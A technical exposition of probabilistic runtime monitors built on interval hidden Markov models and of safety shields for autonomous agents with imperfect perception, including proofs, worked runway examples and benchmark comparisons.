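Skurka and colleagues build their monitors on *interval hidden Markov models*. Such a model has states, readings and known sensor probabilities, like an ordinary hidden Markov model, but it gives only lower and upper bounds for the initial distribution and the transitions:

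$$\iota_l(s) \le \iota(s) \le \iota_u(s), \qquad P_l(s,s') \le P(s)(s') \le P_u(s,s')$$

An ordinary hidden Markov model *refines* the interval model if it has the same states and readings and its probabilities satisfy all the bounds. If the sensor's error rates are uncertain too, the modeller can make the reading part of the state, which turns those error rates into transition probabilities.

### Ideal and cautious monitors

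To judge a monitor built on uncertain numbers, one needs a standard for comparison. Skurka and colleagues define a monitor as a function $M$ that assigns a risk between 0 and 1 to every trace. For a path $\pi$, let $r(\pi)$ be the probability that the system violates its safety requirement within the next $h$ steps. The *ideal monitor* $M^*$ minimises the mean squared error

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau) \sum_\pi \Pr(\pi \mid \tau)\,\big(M(\tau) - r(\pi)\big)^2$$

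We can minimise the error separately for each trace. The inner sum equals the variance of the risk given $\tau$, which no monitor can change, plus the squared distance between $M(\tau)$ and the average risk given $\tau$. The ideal monitor therefore reports that average. If the system is a hidden Markov model with known probabilities, this average is the expected state risk, which the forward algorithm computes.

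A *cautious* monitor satisfies $M(\tau) \ge M^*(\tau)$ for every trace. A monitor that always reports 1 is cautious, so caution alone is not enough to make a monitor useful. The aim is a cautious monitor whose reports are as close as possible to the ideal ones, on average over the traces.

For an interval model, Skurka and colleagues take the highest risk over all refining models. Write $R_{H'}(\tau)$ for the expected risk under the model $H'$, and suppose that the true system is a hidden Markov model $H$ within the intervals. Then $H$ is one of the candidates for the maximum, so

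$$M_{\text{int}}(\tau) = \max_{H'} R_{H'}(\tau) \;\ge\; R_H(\tau) = M^*(\tau)$$

The maximum excludes models that cannot produce the trace but always includes $H$, which produced it, so the monitor is cautious.

The state risks depend on the same uncertain probabilities, so each candidate model must use its own state risks, or all of them must use an upper bound. Skurka and colleagues use an upper bound in their worked example, where a state that leads to the forbidden state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 gets a one-step risk of 0.3. The proof does not cover how engineers obtain intervals that contain the true probabilities, which is the harder part.

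### One unknown model, or a new choice at every step

A probability interval can describe either a fixed but unknown probability or one that changes over time. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate both with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with the same unknown probability throughout the flight, whereas the probability that wind makes it drift changes as the wind does.

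The worst-case probability can be much higher if $q$ may change between steps than if it is fixed. Suppose a vehicle waits beside a runway and the sensor always gives the same reading. In each step, a waiting vehicle enters the runway with probability $q$. It spends exactly one step there and then leaves for good. It is on the runway after two steps only if it waits once and then enters. If $q$ is fixed, the probability of this is $(1-q)q$, which is at most 1/4. If $q$ may change, the worst case combines its lowest value in the first step with its highest in the second.

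| Interval for $q$ | Highest risk, $q$ fixed | Highest risk, $q$ free at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.3025 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.2601 |

The same gap appears if the first step is in the trace and the second is in the forecast, because an upper bound on the state risk uses the highest $q$ even when the trace is evidence for a lower value.

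Skurka and colleagues define the maximum over models with fixed probabilities, as in the dented blade case, but their algorithm computes the maximum when probabilities can change between time steps. It unrolls the interval model, giving each state one copy per time step, and converts the result into a Markov decision process whose scheduler chooses the uncertain probabilities. Skurka and colleagues describe a one-to-one correspondence between these schedulers and the refining models. This holds for the unrolled model but not for the original, because a scheduler may choose $q = 0.25$ in one copy of a state and $q = 0.75$ in the next, which no single refining model of the original can do. In the example, the definition gives 0.25 and the algorithm gives 0.5625.

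The algorithm remains cautious because a scheduler that never changes its choice can reproduce any fixed model, but it is more pessimistic than the definition requires. For a learned model, this extra pessimism is hard to justify as a description of the uncertainty, because an estimation error stays fixed, like the dent in the blade. However, the step-by-step version also protects against probabilities that do drift within their bounds, and the table shows that the extra pessimism shrinks as the intervals narrow.

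It is also much easier to compute. In the unrolled model, let $x_t(s,s')$ be the probability that the readings match the trace up to time $t$ and the system then moves from $s$ to $s'$, and let $Y_t(s)$ be the total of these flows out of $s$. The intervals become

$$P_l(s,s')\,Y_t(s) \;\le\; x_t(s,s') \;\le\; P_u(s,s')\,Y_t(s)$$

These constraints are linear, so a linear program can still compute the worst-case trace risk in polynomial time. Requiring a fixed model would force the ratio $x_t(s,s')/Y_t(s)$ to be the same at every time $t$, which is not a linear constraint. The translation to a Markov decision process can be much larger than the linear program, because it gives a state one action for each extreme distribution that its intervals allow. A state with 20 possible successors, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, would have 184,756 actions, while the linear program needs 20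 flow variables for each copy of the state.

For a fixed model, the risk is a ratio of polynomials in the unknown probabilities, and its maximum may lie inside an interval, as it does at $q = 1/2$ in the example. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017), in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, note that tools for models with fixed unknown parameters compute such functions explicitly, which limits them to rather few parameters. That is too few for a learned monitor model, which has thousands of uncertain transitions.

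### When the two assumptions agree

In some problems, it makes no difference whether the probabilities are fixed or can change over time. Bart and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest probabilities of *ever* reaching a given state are the same in both cases, because an adversary's best choice does not depend on the time. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a similar result for total discounted rewards. If the agent's policy depends only on the current state and the uncertainty for each state-action pair is independent of the others, some fixed choice of probabilities is as bad for the agent as any changing one.

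This argument fails for a trace because the monitor estimates where the system is after exactly these readings, and the worst probability for a state may depend on how many readings remain. Grand-Clément's result extends to a finite horizon if each period has its own copy of the states, which unrolling creates. A path visits each copy at most once, so in the unrolled model it makes no difference whether a choice is fixed or remade at each visit. The difference arises when the original model is unrolled, because copies of the same state can then have different probabilities.

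In the runway example with $q$ between 0.2 and 0.3, even the trace makes no difference. A vehicle is more likely to be on the runway at the next step if one is there now than if the runway is Clear, so the highest $q$ is the worst case at every step, and the upper bound is 0.79 under both assumptions.

Bovy and colleagues compare uncertain probabilities that stay fixed with ones that can change, for an agent that acts on partial observations while an adversary, called nature, picks the probabilities. They prove that the two cases can have different optimal values, even under conditions where the values would be the same for an agent that sees everything. In one small example, the agent can secure an expected reward of 66⅔ if nature must commit at the start, but only 65½ if nature can choose again at each step. An agent with partial information generally relies on memory, and in this example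 nature also does better by using earlier observations. Bovy and colleagues also define intermediate cases, in which nature may postpone some choices but must eventually commit to them.

Researchers working on imprecise hidden Markov models have mostly studied a different question, whether the choice of distribution at one step may depend on earlier hidden states. Under *strong independence*, each extreme model uses one distribution per time step and current state, regardless of how the system got there. *Epistemic irrelevance*, which De Cooman and colleagues describe as the weaker condition, lets the choice depend on the history. In *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) prove that both conditions give the same bounds for the last hidden state, given any readings, and that these bounds can be computed in polynomial time. The first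 result matches the finding that history-dependent schedulers add no beliefs about the current state.

Strong independence and epistemic irrelevance agree only about the last state. In a four-variable example from Mauá and colleagues, the lower bound on the probability of a reading from the first hidden state, given a reading from the second, is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under epistemic irrelevance. Neither condition requires the distributions at different times to be equal, so Mauá and colleagues' polynomial-time result applies to probabilities that can change over time and does not settle how hard the dented-blade version is.

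### Narrowing the intervals with data

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs in which the true states are visible. They assume that the engineers know the states and the possible transitions, for instance from Newtonian physics, so the learner only has to estimate the probabilities.

The method comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Every uncertain transition starts with an interval such as $[\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. It also has a *strength*, a notional number of earlier observations behind the interval, which is itself given as a range from $n_l$ to $n_u$. Suppose the new data contain $N$ visits to a state, and $k$ of them lead to a particular successor. The learner replaces each end $I$ of that transition's interval by

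$$I' = \frac{n\,I + k}{n + N}$$

and then adds $N$ to both strengths. It normally uses $n = n_u$. If some observed frequency out of the state lies below its interval, the learner uses the smaller strength $n_l$ for the lower ends, and if some frequency lies above, it does so for the upper ends. Surprising data therefore move the interval further, and may even widen it.

If a Clear vehicle enters the runway on 25 of 100 occasions, the settings that Suilen and colleagues used ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and strengths from 5 to 10) give an interval for $q$ of 0.227 to 0.318. With 250 of 1,000 occasions, the interval narrows to 0.248 to 0.257, and the risk after two "runway" readings lies between 0.748 and 0.756.

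Skurka and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows without limit, the intervals converge to the true probabilities and the monitors converge to the ideal one. This requires the learned model to have the same states as the true system. The result does not guarantee that the monitor is cautious after any finite amount of data.

In the example, the width of the interval is about $10/(10+N)$, while the random error in the frequency $k/N$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With more data, the interval therefore gets closer to the true $q$ but becomes more likely to exclude it. If the true $q$ is 1/4, an interval from one batch of 100 occasions contains it about two thirds of the time, one from 1,000 occasions about 28% of the time, and one from 10,000 about 9% of the time. Suilen and colleagues acknowledge that an interval may exclude the true probability for a time and say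 that later data will correct it. Until then, the proof that the monitor is cautious does not apply. The resulting error may be small. If $q$ is really 0.27, for example, 250 entries in 1,000 occasions are not unusual, and the monitor reports at most 0.756 where the ideal monitor reports 0.766.

Other intervals do have a guarantee for finite data. Suilen and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality, by which the frequency after $N$ independent observations is within

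$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

of the true probability, except with probability at most $\gamma$. For 250 entries in 1,000 occasions and $\gamma = 0.01$, this gives $q$ between about 0.2 and 0.3, the interval at the start of this section. To cover a whole model at once, engineers have to divide $\gamma$ among its transitions. (The formula printed in the paper divides $\delta$ instead, which would make the intervals narrower.) For a model with 5,557 transitions, $\delta$ grows from 0.051 to 0.083, assuming 1,000 visits to every state. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, use intervals with this sort of guarantee to certify how well a policy performs in environments it has not met before. A monitor built on them would be cautious with a stated confidence, but it would need far more data to be equally precise.

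The faster method has an advantage when the system changes. Suilen and colleagues cap the strengths, which limits how far old data can outweigh new data. They tested this on a 30-state chain by swapping the transition probabilities partway through. Of the methods they compared, only the capped intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the Hoeffding guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

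### Deciding where to sample next

Ordinary simulation visits common states again and again, so their intervals soon become narrow while those of rare states stay wide. The rare states may be the ones that matter for safety. Skurka and colleagues therefore let the monitor's own uncertainty direct the sampling:

1. Simulate the system and record a set of traces.
2. For each trace, compute the highest and lowest risk that the current intervals allow. The difference is the width of its *risk interval*.
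3. Stop if the average width is below a threshold $\theta$.
4. Otherwise, take the traces whose width exceeds $\theta$. Draw hidden states that the system could have been in along each of them, start new simulations from those states, and update the intervals with the results.
5. Keep the wide traces, add fresh ones, and go back to step 2.

In the basic version, Skurka and colleagues cut each wide trace at evenly spaced points and draw the hidden states from the model's belief at each cut. A second version first checks whether the width comes from the forecast or from the past. If the risk of a state at the end of the trace is uncertain, the simulations start there. Otherwise, they start at the beginning. The second version performed marginally better on average. Both versions need a simulator that can start in any chosen state, so recordings of real landings are not enough.

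The stopping rule measures how much the admissible models disagree with one another, not how far they are from the true system, so intervals that are narrow but wrong will pass. With $\theta = 0$ the loop never stops early, and the convergence result still applies.

### How the learned monitors compare with the ideal one

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on versions of the 2021 benchmarks and on Snakes and Ladders, where the "risk" is the chance of reaching the final square.

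| Benchmark | Trace length | Horizon | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and Ladders | 15 | 5 | 101 | 502 |
| evadeV-5-3 | 10 | 20 | 1,001 | 3,878 |
| evadeV-6-3 | 12 | 20 | 2,161 | 8,667 |
| airport-A-7-10-10 | 15 | 25 | 1,170 | 5,557 |
| airport-A-7-40-20 | 125 | 35 | 10,760 | 56,577 |
| airport-B-7-40-20 | 125 | 35 | 21,520 | 152,170 |

They ran each method ten times per benchmark and tested the monitors on 500 traces, or 200 for the two largest models. For four of the benchmarks they also tried a *coarse* version, in which the learner does not receive some of the system's variables and the convergence result does not hold.

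The comparison included two monitors that use no model of the system. One used regression to predict the risk directly from the readings. The other used *conformal prediction*, which trains a neural network to estimate the risk and then calibrates the estimate on held-out data. Both received as many samples as the interval learner had used in total.

The table gives miss rates and false alarm rates, averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor makes errors here, though it would make none under van der Maas and Junges's definition, which counts errors relative to the risk.

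| Benchmark | Rate | Ideal | Interval model | Regression | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport-A-7-10-10 | misses | 0.725 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.383 |
| | false alarms | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.503 |
| airport-A-7-10-10, coarse | misses | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| | false alarms | 0.167 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.591 |
| Snakes and Ladders, coarse | misses | 0.689 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.506 |
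| | false alarms | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.493 |

The averages look high because they include thresholds near 1, where a monitor almost never raises an alarm. A safety monitor would use a low threshold, so the averages are better for comparing methods than for predicting performance in practice.

On the airport model, the interval monitor stays very close to the ideal one but is slightly more cautious. Regression misses more violations on all three models. Conformal prediction misses fewer, but only by raising false alarms about half the time, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its design for systems with deterministic dynamics. The comparison favours the interval method in one respect, because its learner receives the hidden states and the list of possible transitions, while the regression has only observable data.

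A stricter test compares the interval monitor with an ordinary hidden Markov model that uses the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. On evadeV-5-3, the ordinary model matches the ideal monitor almost exactly on average, with 0.761 for misses and 0.171 for false alarms, against 0.761 and 0.170. The interval monitor has fewer misses (0.706) and more false alarms (0.214). It is preferable because it almost always overestimates the risk, whereas the point-estimate monitor underestimates it on almost half of the traces, though usually by a small margin. The interval monitor overestimates the risk more consistently than the 28% calculation would suggest, probably because rare transitions keep wide intervals and the monitor combines the worst values of many intervals.

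Point estimates can also be badly wrong. If a state appears three times in the learner's data and a dangerous transition never follows, the observed frequency of that transition is 0, while the interval with the settings above still reaches 0.62. Skurka and colleagues built a benchmark, unlikely-15, with 15 sections that are increasingly hard to reach by simulation. On some of its high-risk traces, the point-estimate monitor reported a low risk.

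Directed sampling helped more on some models than on others. On the coarse evadeV-6-3 model, it reduced the final average distance from the ideal monitor from 0.075 to 0.047 and matched ordinary sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states. On airport-A-7-10-10, the distance fell only from 0.014 to 0.012.

### Missing variables, large models and speed

The interval monitor failed most clearly on the coarse Snakes and Ladders model, where it reported too low a risk on a significant number of traces, though on fewer than the point-estimate monitor did. At some thresholds it missed more violations than the ideal monitor, even though its average miss rate was lower. When a model leaves out a variable, one of its states stands for several real situations with different transition probabilities, and the right probability depends on the history. More data then narrow the interval around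 an average of those probabilities. An interval around the average cannot be relied on to make up for the missing variable, so the remedy, as with the inverted camera, is to add that variable to the model.

Model size was the other obstacle. Learning on the full airport-B-7-40-20 model did not finish within 12 hours. On the largest models that did finish, every method's reports were far from the ideal monitor's, and Skurka and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from these results. They suspect that the stopping threshold was too high and that violations were too rare in the simulated runs.

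The more cautious interval monitor also takes more computing time. On evadeV-6-3, with traces of 12 readings, it took 20 milliseconds per answer on average, compared with 1.8 for the point-estimate model, 1.6 for conformal prediction and 0.003 for regression. Learning the interval model took about 110 seconds with directed sampling and 220 without it, compared with 9 for the point-estimate model. Skurka and colleagues did not optimise for speed, and they used 16 cores of a server processor. Twenty milliseconds per answer would be fast enough for many sensors, but the interval monitor unrolls the whole trace, so each answer takes longer as readings accumulate.

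## Using belief sets to block unsafe actions

An autonomous agent can use worst-case risk to choose its next action. Before each step, a shield computes which actions are safe enough and blocks the rest. Scarbro and Mangal built a shield for an agent whose dynamics the engineers know exactly. The agent also knows which actions it has taken, so the model contains no open choices. Many beliefs can still fit the same history, because the engineers estimated the sensor's error probabilities from labelled data and know them only as intervals. Skurka and colleagues instead worked with a known sensor and uncertain transitions.

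### From a belief set to a decision

Suppose first that the agent could see the true state. A *perfect-perception shield* $\Omega$ lists the actions allowed in each state. Scarbro and Mangal take a set $C$ of safe states and allow an action if it leads to a state in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$:

$$\Omega(s) = \Big\{\, a \;\Big|\; \sum_{s' \in C} P(s,a)(s') \ge \gamma \,\Big\}$$

The agent must also be able to remain in $C$, or the shield could allow a step into a dead end. Scarbro and Mangal therefore require that from every state in $C$, some policy keeps the system in $C$ for a given number of steps with at least a given probability.

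The real agent has only a belief set $\mathcal{B}$. Under a single belief $b$, the probability that $\Omega$ allows action $a$ in the true state is

$$\varphi_a(b) = \sum_{s \,:\, a \in \Omega(s)} b(s)$$

The shield permits $a$ if $\varphi_a(b) \ge \beta$ for every belief $b$ in $\mathcal{B}$, where $\beta$ is a threshold such as 0.9.

This condition is equivalent to a bound on the worst-case trace risk. If a state has risk 1 when $\Omega$ forbids $a$ there and 0 otherwise, the shield permits $a$ exactly when the worst-case trace risk is at most $1-\beta$. A shield is therefore equivalent to a set of monitors, one per action, that share a belief set but each have their own state risks.

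For the aircraft approaching the runway, suppose $\Omega$ allows landing only if the vehicle is Clear, and allows going around in either case. After two "clear" readings, the probability of Runway can be as high as 0.3, so landing is allowed with probability at least 0.7. With $\beta = 0.9$, the shield blocks the landing and the aircraft goes around.

If no action passes the test, the agent is *stuck*. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a stuck system should abort or return to manual control if it can. Getting stuck is not a failure, but a shield that leaves the agent stuck most of the time is of little use.

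### Intervals for the sensor's error rates

To estimate the sensor probabilities, the engineers collect sensor outputs for which they know the true state. If $k$ of the $n$ samples from state $s$ gave the reading $z$, the observed frequency is $k/n$. Scarbro and Mangal put a *Clopper–Pearson interval* around it. For an error probability $\alpha$, the lower end is the value of $\mathrm{obs}(s)(z)$ at which $k$ or more such readings would have probability $\alpha/2$, and the upper end is the value at which $k$ or fewer would. Unlike many approximate intervals, this one contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every sample size.

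All of a shield's intervals must be right at once, so Scarbro and Mangal divide the permitted error among them, which makes each interval wider. Suppose a sensor never produces a certain wrong reading in 100 samples. With $\alpha = 0.05$ for that reading alone, the upper end of its interval is 3.6%. Dividing the same 0.05 equally among the 256 intervals of a model with 16 states and 16 readings raises that upper end to 8.8%.

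The calculation assumes independent samples, which consecutive video frames usually are not. It also assumes that the sensor's error rates in each state are the same in use as in the data. A change in how often the agent visits each state does not invalidate the intervals, because they are estimated separately for each state. But fog that was absent from the training images could push an error rate outside its interval.

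### Updating the envelope

Storing the vertices of the exact belief set could take too much memory, so Scarbro and Mangal store a belief envelope, which records how far the set extends in each of several directions chosen in advance. In their implementation, these directions give the lowest and highest probability of each state. After the agent takes action $a$ and receives the reading $z$, the envelope is updated in four steps.

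1. *Predict.* Each belief $b$ in the old envelope gives predicted probabilities $y(s') = \sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a)(s')$.
2. *Weight.* The mass of each state becomes $u(s) = y(s)\,w(s)$, where $w(s)$ may be any value in the interval for the reading $z$ in state $s$. A product of two unknowns is not linear, so Scarbro and Mangal replace it with linear inequalities that every true product satisfies, known as a *McCormick relaxation*.
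3. *Normalise.* The new belief is $b'(s) = u(s)/\sum_{s''}u(s'')$. The division disappears after the same change of scale that made the unrolled trace problem a linear program.
4. *Bound.* For each direction, a linear program finds the most extreme value that any new belief can reach. These values define the new envelope.

With $n$ states, the last step requires solving $2n$ linear programs. The shield then solves one more for each action to find the lowest value of $\varphi_a$ in the envelope. Because the envelope contains the exact set, the shield blocks every action it would block using the exact set, and may block others.

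Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states, between which the system never moves. The old envelope gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has two readings, with these intervals:

| State | Probability of reading A | Probability of reading B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The agent receives reading A. In each state, the probabilities of readings A and B must add up to 1, which narrows the intervals. In state 1, B has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so A has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. In state 2, the same calculation gives A a probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

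The new probability of state 1 is lowest if the old one was 0.4, reading A is as unlikely as possible in state 1, and it is as likely as possible in state 2:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54$$

The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.87$$

Without the narrowing, the range would be 0.46 to 0.93. If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case probability of being allowed is 7/13, so a shield with $\beta = 0.6$ blocks it.

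### Whether the exact set is convex

The exact belief set stays convex in the version Scarbro and Mangal's shield uses, where the sensor probabilities may change at every step, although they remark that the set can become non-convex after one update. The following derivation from their constraints shows why it stays convex.

Let $w^-(s)$ and $w^+(s)$ be the ends of the narrowed interval for the reading received. For a given $y(s)$, the product $y(s)\,w(s)$ can take every value between $w^-(s)\,y(s)$ and $w^+(s)\,y(s)$, and no others. The unknown $w(s)$ can therefore be eliminated:

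$$w^-(s)\,y(s) \;\le\; u(s) \;\le\; w^+(s)\,y(s)$$

These bounds are linear in $y$ and $u$, and $y$ is linear in the old belief, so if the old belief set is convex, the possible masses $u$ also form a convex set. Normalisation maps line segments to line segments, as in the general convexity proof, so the new belief set is convex too.

Eliminating $w(s)$ in the same way reduces the McCormick inequalities to the two bounds above, so the McCormick relaxation loses no precision. The envelope is loose only because the bounding step keeps a range for each state and discards how the probabilities depend on one another.

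Non-convexity does arise when a single unknown sensor model is held fixed over several updates. Take the three-state runway model, which records whether a Clear vehicle has been on the runway before, and let the driver go half the time. The sensor outputs "runway" with probability 3/4 for a vehicle on the runway, and with an unknown probability $e$ between 1/4 and 1/2 for a Clear one. After two "runway" readings, the masses of Clear throughout, Clear again and Runway are in the proportions

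$$48e^2 \;:\; 4e \;:\; 12e+9$$

| False "runway" rate $e$ | Clear throughout | Clear again | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 at both steps | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 at both steps | 12/29 | 2/29 | 15/29 |
| 3/8 at both steps | 9/29 | 2/29 | 18/29 |
| changing (see below) | 1/3 | 1/15 | 3/5 |

The belief in the last row lies on the segment between the first two beliefs, but no fixed $e$ produces it. The last row makes Runway nine times as likely as Clear again, which requires $e = 3/8$. With that value, Clear throughout would be 4.5 times as likely as Clear again, but in the last row it is five times as likely. The beliefs produced by fixed values of $e$ therefore form a curve that is not a convex set.

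If the rate may change between steps, a rate of 3/8 at the first step can lead to the missing belief. At the second step, the rate is then 5/12 for a vehicle that has been Clear throughout and 3/8 for one that has returned to Clear. All these values are within the interval.

The number of vertices can grow exponentially, so the other argument for an envelope still holds. But the linear bounds also make it possible to find the exact worst case without listing vertices. A monitor could unroll the agent's whole history, apply the bounds at every step, and solve one linear program per action. For a model with 16 states and a history of 20 steps, this needs about 320 unknown masses. An open choice, such as a driver's, would only add flow variables. Scarbro and Mangal prefer the envelope because its size does not grow with the history, and they report no test of the unrolled version.

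They estimated how loose the envelope is by comparing it with samples of beliefs the agent could hold. On a taxiing benchmark, the envelope's lowest value of $\varphi_a$ was on average 0.048 below the lowest value among the samples. The samples can miss the true worst case, so this figure may exaggerate the looseness. A gap of that size still matters near a high threshold. With $\beta = 0.95$, for example, an action with an exact worst case of 0.97 could be given a lower bound of 0.92 and be blocked. When the samples came from sensor models that stayed fixed throughout a run, the average gap was 0.063. The increase is the extra pessimism from allowing the sensor to change at every step.

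### How the guarantee weakens over time

Suppose that the system starts in $C$ and that the agent takes only actions the shield permits. Scarbro and Mangal prove that

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \ge \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that all the intervals computed from the data contain the true values. If they do, the action is allowed in the true state with probability at least $\beta$ at every step, and an allowed action keeps the system in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. The proof multiplies these factors over $H$ steps.

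One step of the proof needs a condition that the theorem does not state. The shield calculates $\varphi_a$ from the history of actions and readings, but the proof needs the probability given both that history and that the system has never left the safe set $C$. These probabilities can differ if the system may leave $C$ and return, because most of the probability calculated for an allowed action could then come from states outside $C$. The proof is valid if the system cannot return to $C$ after leaving it and $\Omega$ allows no action outside $C$.

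The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

| $\beta\gamma$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.122 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.905 |

To guarantee 99% safety over 20 steps, or two seconds for an agent that makes ten decisions per second, $\beta\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9995. The highest threshold in the experiments was 0.95.

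A threshold on each action cannot easily control the risk of a whole run. Suppose the acceptable risk for a run is 5% and two of its steps each offer a useful action with a 3% risk. Either action is acceptable alone, but taking both gives a risk of 5.9%. A shield that permits both is unsafe, while one that always blocks one of them is stricter than necessary for an agent that would take only that one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Classical shields, which tolerate no failures, guarantee safety and block no more than they must, but shields that allow an acceptable probability of failure cannot preserve both of these strong guarantees. The paper constructs shields that keep the safety guarantee.

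### Shields without a belief set

A much simpler shield tracks only the support of the belief. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) call a support *winning* if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid every bad state. Their shield permits an action only if every support that could result is also winning. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support, so the engineers need to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. If the aim is only to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur in reality.

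Carr and colleagues applied the shield to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The shield kept agents safe while they explored, and often helped them learn faster because they spent less time on unsafe actions. An agent that received the support as extra information but had no shield still made unsafe choices.

This shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001. The runway sensor can give either reading in either position, so the shield would never permit a landing that is unsafe in one of those positions.

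The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues uses probabilities but does not use the history. It applies conformal prediction to the perception network, which then outputs a set of states instead of a single estimate. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield permits an action only if $\Omega$ allows it in every state in the set. The method needs no model of the camera or the network, but its coverage guarantee requires the calibration data and the data in use to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that their order carries no information. A shield can violate this requirement because changing the agent's actions also changes which states the agent visits.

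### Failures and stuck runs in four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared these approaches on four models:

- *TaxiNet* is an aircraft that must stay near the centreline while taxiing. It has 16 states and 16 readings, and its sensor errors come from real perception data.
- *Obstacle* is a robot on a grid with obstacles. It has 50 states but only three readings, and its sensor errors are synthetic.
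- *CartPole* is a cart that balances a pole. It has 82 states and 82 readings, with a perception model trained for the experiment.
- *Refuel* is a robot that must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel. It has 344 states and 29 readings, none of which directly reveals a crash or an empty tank. Its sensor errors are also synthetic.

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed each action. If the shield blocked it, the agent took a random permitted action instead. Each run lasted 15 to 30 steps, depending on the benchmark, and the agent either failed, got stuck or finished safely.

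The comparison included the envelope, a shield with a single belief based on the observed error frequencies, one that tracked 500 sampled beliefs, and one that used only the latest reading. In the "random" condition, each run used a sensor model drawn from within the intervals. In the "adversarial" condition, the sensor model was fixed and came from a search for one that caused many failures. The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs, out of 200 per condition, with each shield at the threshold where it had the fewest failures.

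| Shield | TaxiNet, random | TaxiNet, adversarial | Obstacle, random | Obstacle, adversarial | CartPole, random | Refuel, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 27 / 34.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 7.5 / 78.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 37.5 / 14 | 16 / 52.5 | 12 / 56.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 34.5 / 22 | 8.5 / 86 | 8.5 / 79 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
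| Support only | 9 / 91 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 | 1.5 / 0 | too slow |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 2 / 98 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often. On Obstacle, only 14% of the envelope shield's runs ended safely, compared with 31.5% for the single-belief shield. The support-based shield hardly let the agent move on either benchmark. On TaxiNet it found no winning support, so its safety guarantee did not apply and some runs still failed.

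The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than it looks in the table. The table shows each shield at the best of nine thresholds, and picking the best of nine noisy results favours lucky ones. At a common threshold of 0.95, with random sensor models, the envelope failed in 34% of runs and the single belief in 35.5%. The difference was larger in the adversarial condition, at 27% against 37.5%. Where the adversarial search could run, it optimised the sensor model against the envelope shield and reused that model for the other shields, so it may not have found their worst cases. On Obstacle, the single belief even failed less often in the adversarial condition than in the random one.

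When Scarbro and Mangal chose the thresholds to maximise safe runs instead, the single belief did better on both benchmarks. On TaxiNet with random sensor models, it completed 63% of runs safely and failed in 36%, while the envelope completed 53% safely and failed in 25.5%. The right choice depends on how much worse a failure is than a stuck agent. For an aircraft that can stop on the taxiway and call a pilot, being stuck may be a minor problem.

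On CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so every shield that ran had few failures and no stuck runs. On Refuel, the readings hide the variables that determine safety, and the shields that avoided all failures blocked almost everything. At a threshold of 0.5, the shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of Refuel runs safely and failed in 3%, while the shield that used a single belief got stuck in 37.5%. The published results include no runs without a shield, so they do not show how many failures the shields prevented.

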